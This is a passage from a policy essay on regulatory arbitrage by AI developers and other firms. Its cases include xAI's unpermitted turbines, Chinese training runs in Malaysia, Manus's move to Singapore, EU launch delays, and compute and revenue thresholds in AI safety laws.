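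The evidence is mixed on whether strict pollution rules drive dirty industry to countries with weaker rules, which economists call pollution havens. Hanna found in 2010 that American multinationals subject to tighter clean-air rules increased their foreign output by 9 percent. Levinson and Taylor estimated in 2008 that, for the average industry, the cost of controlling pollution explained about a tenth of the growth in American trade with Canada and Mexico.

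Shapiro and Walker found in 2018 that American factories' emissions of major air pollutants fell by about 60 percent between 1990 and 2008, mainly because factories made the same products more cleanly. If the drop had come mainly from dirty production moving abroad, the mix of products would have changed more. Most manufacturers probably choose locations based more on customers, workers and transport than on the cost of pollution rules.

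The exceptions can still hurt people. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, it sent more used batteries to Mexico for recycling. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found that newborns' health worsened within two miles of the Mexican plants.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in September 2021. A few months earlier, Hong Kong's government had said that it would license exchanges and let them serve only professional investors. The Bahamas had just passed a law designed to attract exchanges. FTX avoided a specific rule by moving, though its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also complained about Hong Kong's long quarantines for travellers. FTX failed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. The Bahamas extradited Bankman-Fried to the United States the next month, and a New York jury later convicted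 him of fraud. The move gave him a friendlier regulator but didn't protect him from American law, because he had dealt with American investors and lenders.

### Following the strictest rule everywhere

Firms sometimes do the opposite and apply the strictest large market's rules to all their customers. Anu Bradford, a law professor, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. It happens when a market is too big to leave and making two versions of a product costs more than making one strict version. Apple put USB-C sockets on new iPhones worldwide in 2023, ahead of a European requirement. But when European law made it accept rival app stores, Apple at first did so only in Europe. Varying software by country costs much less than making a second kind of phone.

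AI developers can vary some things by country more easily than others. A filter, a feature or an age check can depend on where the user is. But a training run produces one model for every country, and a developer that has already tested it for Europe saves nothing by ignoring the results in Texas. People in Brazil can also read a safety framework published for California. Rules about training, testing and disclosure should therefore have more effect outside the places that adopt them than rules about what a chatbot may say. Timing is an exception, because a developer can launch elsewhere while it is still doing the work that Europe requires.

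### xAI's gas turbines

A developer's move is good evidence that it wanted to escape stricter rules only if someone can name the rule it avoided, and if chips, power, taxes or investors don't explain the move equally well. With xAI's power plants near Memphis, it is easier to name the rule than to exclude the other explanations.

xAI wanted electricity for its data centres sooner than the grid could supply it, so it brought in gas turbines. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a large source of pollution needs a permit, and regulators then decide which pollution controls it must use. More than 30 turbines powered the first data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, for over a year before xAI got a permit in July 2025, according to E&E News' *Musk faces another lawsuit over data center power*. xAI argued that turbines needed no permit unless they ran for a year. The Environmental Protection Agency then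 clarified that they did.

For a second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Rozier reports in *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven* that state officials told the company it could run 27 of them without an air permit because they were "temporary" and "mobile". The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, alleging in a complaint published by its lawyers at Earthjustice that xAI avoided the review of pollution controls by never applying for a permit.

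Mississippi had by then approved a permit for 41 turbines at the site, and campaigners appealed it, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026). Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines, so It Naturally Added More* reports that xAI had 46 "temporary-mobile" turbines there a month after the lawsuit.

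Moving to Mississippi doesn't explain how xAI avoided the permit. The Clean Air Act, which the NAACP alleges xAI violated, applies in both states, and the company had already run turbines without a permit in Tennessee. Southaven also had a former power station that xAI could buy, so the search for quick power explains the location at least as well as looser rules do.

The possible penalty is small compared with the value of speed. The NAACP seeks up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026). Daily violations for a month would bring the total to about $3.8 million. A developer that expects an extra month to improve its competitive position might be willing to pay that.

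### Chinese training runs in Malaysia

Chinese developers are a much clearer case. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data between them, on 15 hard drives each. Their employer had rented about 300 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips there and planned to bring the finished model back to China, according to Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*. The company had earlier worked through a Singapore subsidiary, but when Nvidia and its sellers began to check more carefully who used the chips, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian one.

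Larger developers did the same. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their newest models in South-East Asia, and such training grew steadily after the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). They usually leased data centres owned by non-Chinese companies, which was legal. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no chips, software or technology, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

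The rule Chinese developers are avoiding here is the American ban on sending certain chips to China. They had to go abroad for better chips because of the ban, so wanting better chips isn't a separate explanation. There are other reasons to use data centers in Malaysia. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* notes that the country has fairly cheap electricity and good submarine cables. ByteDance planned a Malaysian cluster of about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips partly to serve customers outside China, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. But these reasons can't explain why engineers would fly data out of China to build a model for use at home.

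The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access would provide about 24 percent of China's AI computing capacity by the end of the year and 31 percent a year later, with about three-quarters of the remote capacity in South-East Asia.

On 15 November 2026, BIS issued a rule meant to close this route. Suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million on the agency's scale of chip performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). By Nvidia's published specifications, that is roughly 760 H100 chips or 330 B200 chips, so ByteDance's planned cluster would be about a hundred times the limit. Chips already installed can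 also need authorisation if the data centre starts renting them to such a customer.

The new rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, whereas the old approach mostly tracked the chips. Analysts have already found a gap that still lets Chinese companies lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

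This is clear arbitrage, but we can learn little from it about how careful developers are. The chip ban is meant to limit China's capabilities, and a developer that trains in Malaysia may test its model just as thoroughly as one that trains in Beijing. The case shows how much trouble developers will go to to avoid a rule that blocks something they need. A rule requiring a few more weeks of tests would burden them less, so they would have less reason to move.

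### Manus's move to Singapore

Manus, a start-up founded in China, became famous in March 2025 for an AI agent that could carry out long tasks by itself. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. Meta bought it in December for a reported $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, China's main economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the sale, although Meta had already absorbed the staff and the business, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

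Manus had several possible reasons to move. American rules largely ban investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury was reportedly examining an earlier investment in Manus by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley firm. A Singaporean company could also get Nvidia's best chips more easily, as Gordon (2026) notes in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*. Moving its headquarters might have let Manus avoid these restrictions, but Singapore also offered access to customers around the world and a better chance of selling the company. There is no public record of how the founders weighed these reasons, so it is plausible but unproven that they moved to get looser rules. None of the likely motives involves an AI safety rule.

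The move didn't free Manus from Chinese law. O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of any legal entity, apparently to reach the technology and people behind the company. China also stopped two of the founders from leaving the country, according to Gordon. The founders considered buying the company back and turning it into a Chinese joint venture, according to The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover*. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that by August, Manus was preparing to operate independently again.

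Other founders may decide not to start in China at all. The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* describes a choice between staying in China and going overseas from day one. Researchers would find it hard to detect companies that start in a country because its rules are looser, since those companies never have to move.

### Products and promises withheld from Europe

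Several developers have launched products later in the EU than elsewhere. Google opened Bard to Americans in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information and Google added explanations and user controls. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe because the same regulator had asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Meta then said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment.

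These cases involve European data protection law, which is older than the AI Act. Meta's decisions count as arbitrage in product launches because the company named European regulation as the reason for them. Meta's explanation isn't conclusive, since blaming regulators for a delay puts pressure on politicians to loosen the rules. But the regulator did make a request to Meta, and users in other countries got the assistant earlier.

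Withholding a product also suggests that the law is hard to avoid. Uber could test the same car on a different road, but Meta could not serve Europeans from a more lenient country. The people the law was meant to protect either got a changed product or waited, losing whatever benefit it would have brought in the meantime. People elsewhere got the unchanged version.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is separate from these delays, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the act and created legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code.

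Neither refusal was regulatory arbitrage, because neither company moved anything or escaped the act. A developer that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the act. Among these companies, the newer ones and those with weaker safety practices weren't consistently less willing to sign. Meta, an incumbent, rejected the code, while xAI, an entrant with a poor safety record, accepted the part about catastrophic risks. Mistral signed everything, though it had no safety framework.

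### Do entrants move more than incumbents?

| Case | Developer | Rule | Arbitrage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines in Southaven | xAI, an entrant | Clean Air Act permit | Not shown, since the rule applied in both states |
| Training in South-East Asia | Alibaba, an entrant, and ByteDance | American ban on chip exports to China | Yes |
| Headquarters in Singapore | Manus, a start-up that makes agents | American limits on investment and chips | Plausible |
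| AI products held back from the EU | Meta, an incumbent | European data protection law | Yes, for launches |
| EU code of practice | Meta and xAI | None avoided | No |

These cases don't show that entrants move more than incumbents. The two clear ones involve some of the richest technology companies in the world. The companies' nationality explains the training runs better than their age does, because the chip ban applies to Chinese companies whether they are new or established. Renting tens of thousands of chips abroad also takes money, lawyers and foreign subsidiaries that a small entrant may not have. DeepSeek reportedly trained in China on chips it had bought before the ban, though The Decoder cites a conflicting report that it used thousands of smuggled chips.

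There is still reason to expect entrants to move more readily than incumbents. An incumbent has thousands of employees, government contracts and customers in every strict market, while an entrant may have a few dozen researchers and no customers. No clear case is known of either kind of AI developer moving to avoid a safety test, but developers have had little to avoid so far because the first such duties are recent. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's law on frontier developers followed in January 2026.

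### Laws that exempt small developers

A developer can also fall outside a law without moving if it is too small. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 also combines revenue and compute thresholds.

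Under SB 53, any developer above the compute limit must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with large revenues must also publish and follow a safety framework and report on catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally. Only these developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. A company such as Safe Superintelligence can avoid the heaviest duties, whatever its valuation, because it sells nothing. xAI and Alibaba can't use the revenue exemption in the same way because they belong to much larger groups.

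The compute limit exempts some capable followers entirely. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters a model uses at once, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, so its main training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 6 percent of California's limit, yet the model slightly outscored Grok 4. Later training would have to use more than fifteen times as much compute as the main training for the total to reach the limit.

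The revenue limit also takes effect late. A developer that earns nothing in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 doesn't become a large developer until 2029. It would therefore face the lighter rules while it was growing fastest, which is when ValuJet and other new airlines got into trouble.

Lawmakers have good reasons to exempt small firms anyway, since fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of their budgets. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half, according to a 2022 study by Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel. Many of the lost apps may have mishandled data, in which case the law was working, but some would have been useful. Most small AI firms also build weak or specialised models that are very unlikely to cause a disaster, and regulators have limited time to inspect them.

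The case against exempting small developers is that they have less to lose from an accident, yet their models can be as dangerous as a large developer's. In Texas, exempting the smallest oil producers would have removed much of the bond rule's benefit.

A law could reduce this problem by separating cheap duties from expensive ones. Publishing test results and reporting accidents cost little, so every developer with a capable model could do both. Governments could pay for the expensive tests, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, so that the cost doesn't keep small firms out.

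### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Some critics suspect that incumbents are seeking protection from rivals through safety laws as well as a joint slowdown. Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European branch, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies "basically form a safety cartel". He thinks many of their fears are sincere, but points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have little to protect them from cheaper competitors. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" that they asked for a slowdown just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices.

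People can support the same law for sincere or selfish reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both favoured closing liquor stores on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because it sent them customers. The bootleggers' support gave lawmakers a reason to check who had shaped the law's details, but it didn't make the Baptists' reasons wrong.

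The state laws don't fit the charge well, because their main duties fall on the incumbents and exempt many of the rivals. The incumbents also didn't all support the laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped finance a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. A company that saw the act as protection from competitors would have had little reason to oppose its sponsor.

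Restrictions aimed at foreign or open-weight models fit the charge better. American officials have discussed restricting Chinese models on national security grounds since Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic warned American policymakers about such models that month, and that OpenAI supports tighter limits on China's access to chips. The companies may be right about the danger, since official tests found DeepSeek's models far easier to misuse. But a ban based on nationality would remove Chinese competitors however careful they were, and would leave careless American ones in the market.

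A fairer rule would treat models with the same abilities and the same kind of release alike, whoever made them. Von Thun prefers the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, secure them and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's limit, and it has no exemption for low revenue. By the estimate above, Kimi K2.5's main training would still have fallen below that threshold, but the European Commission can add a model to the group if its abilities justify it.
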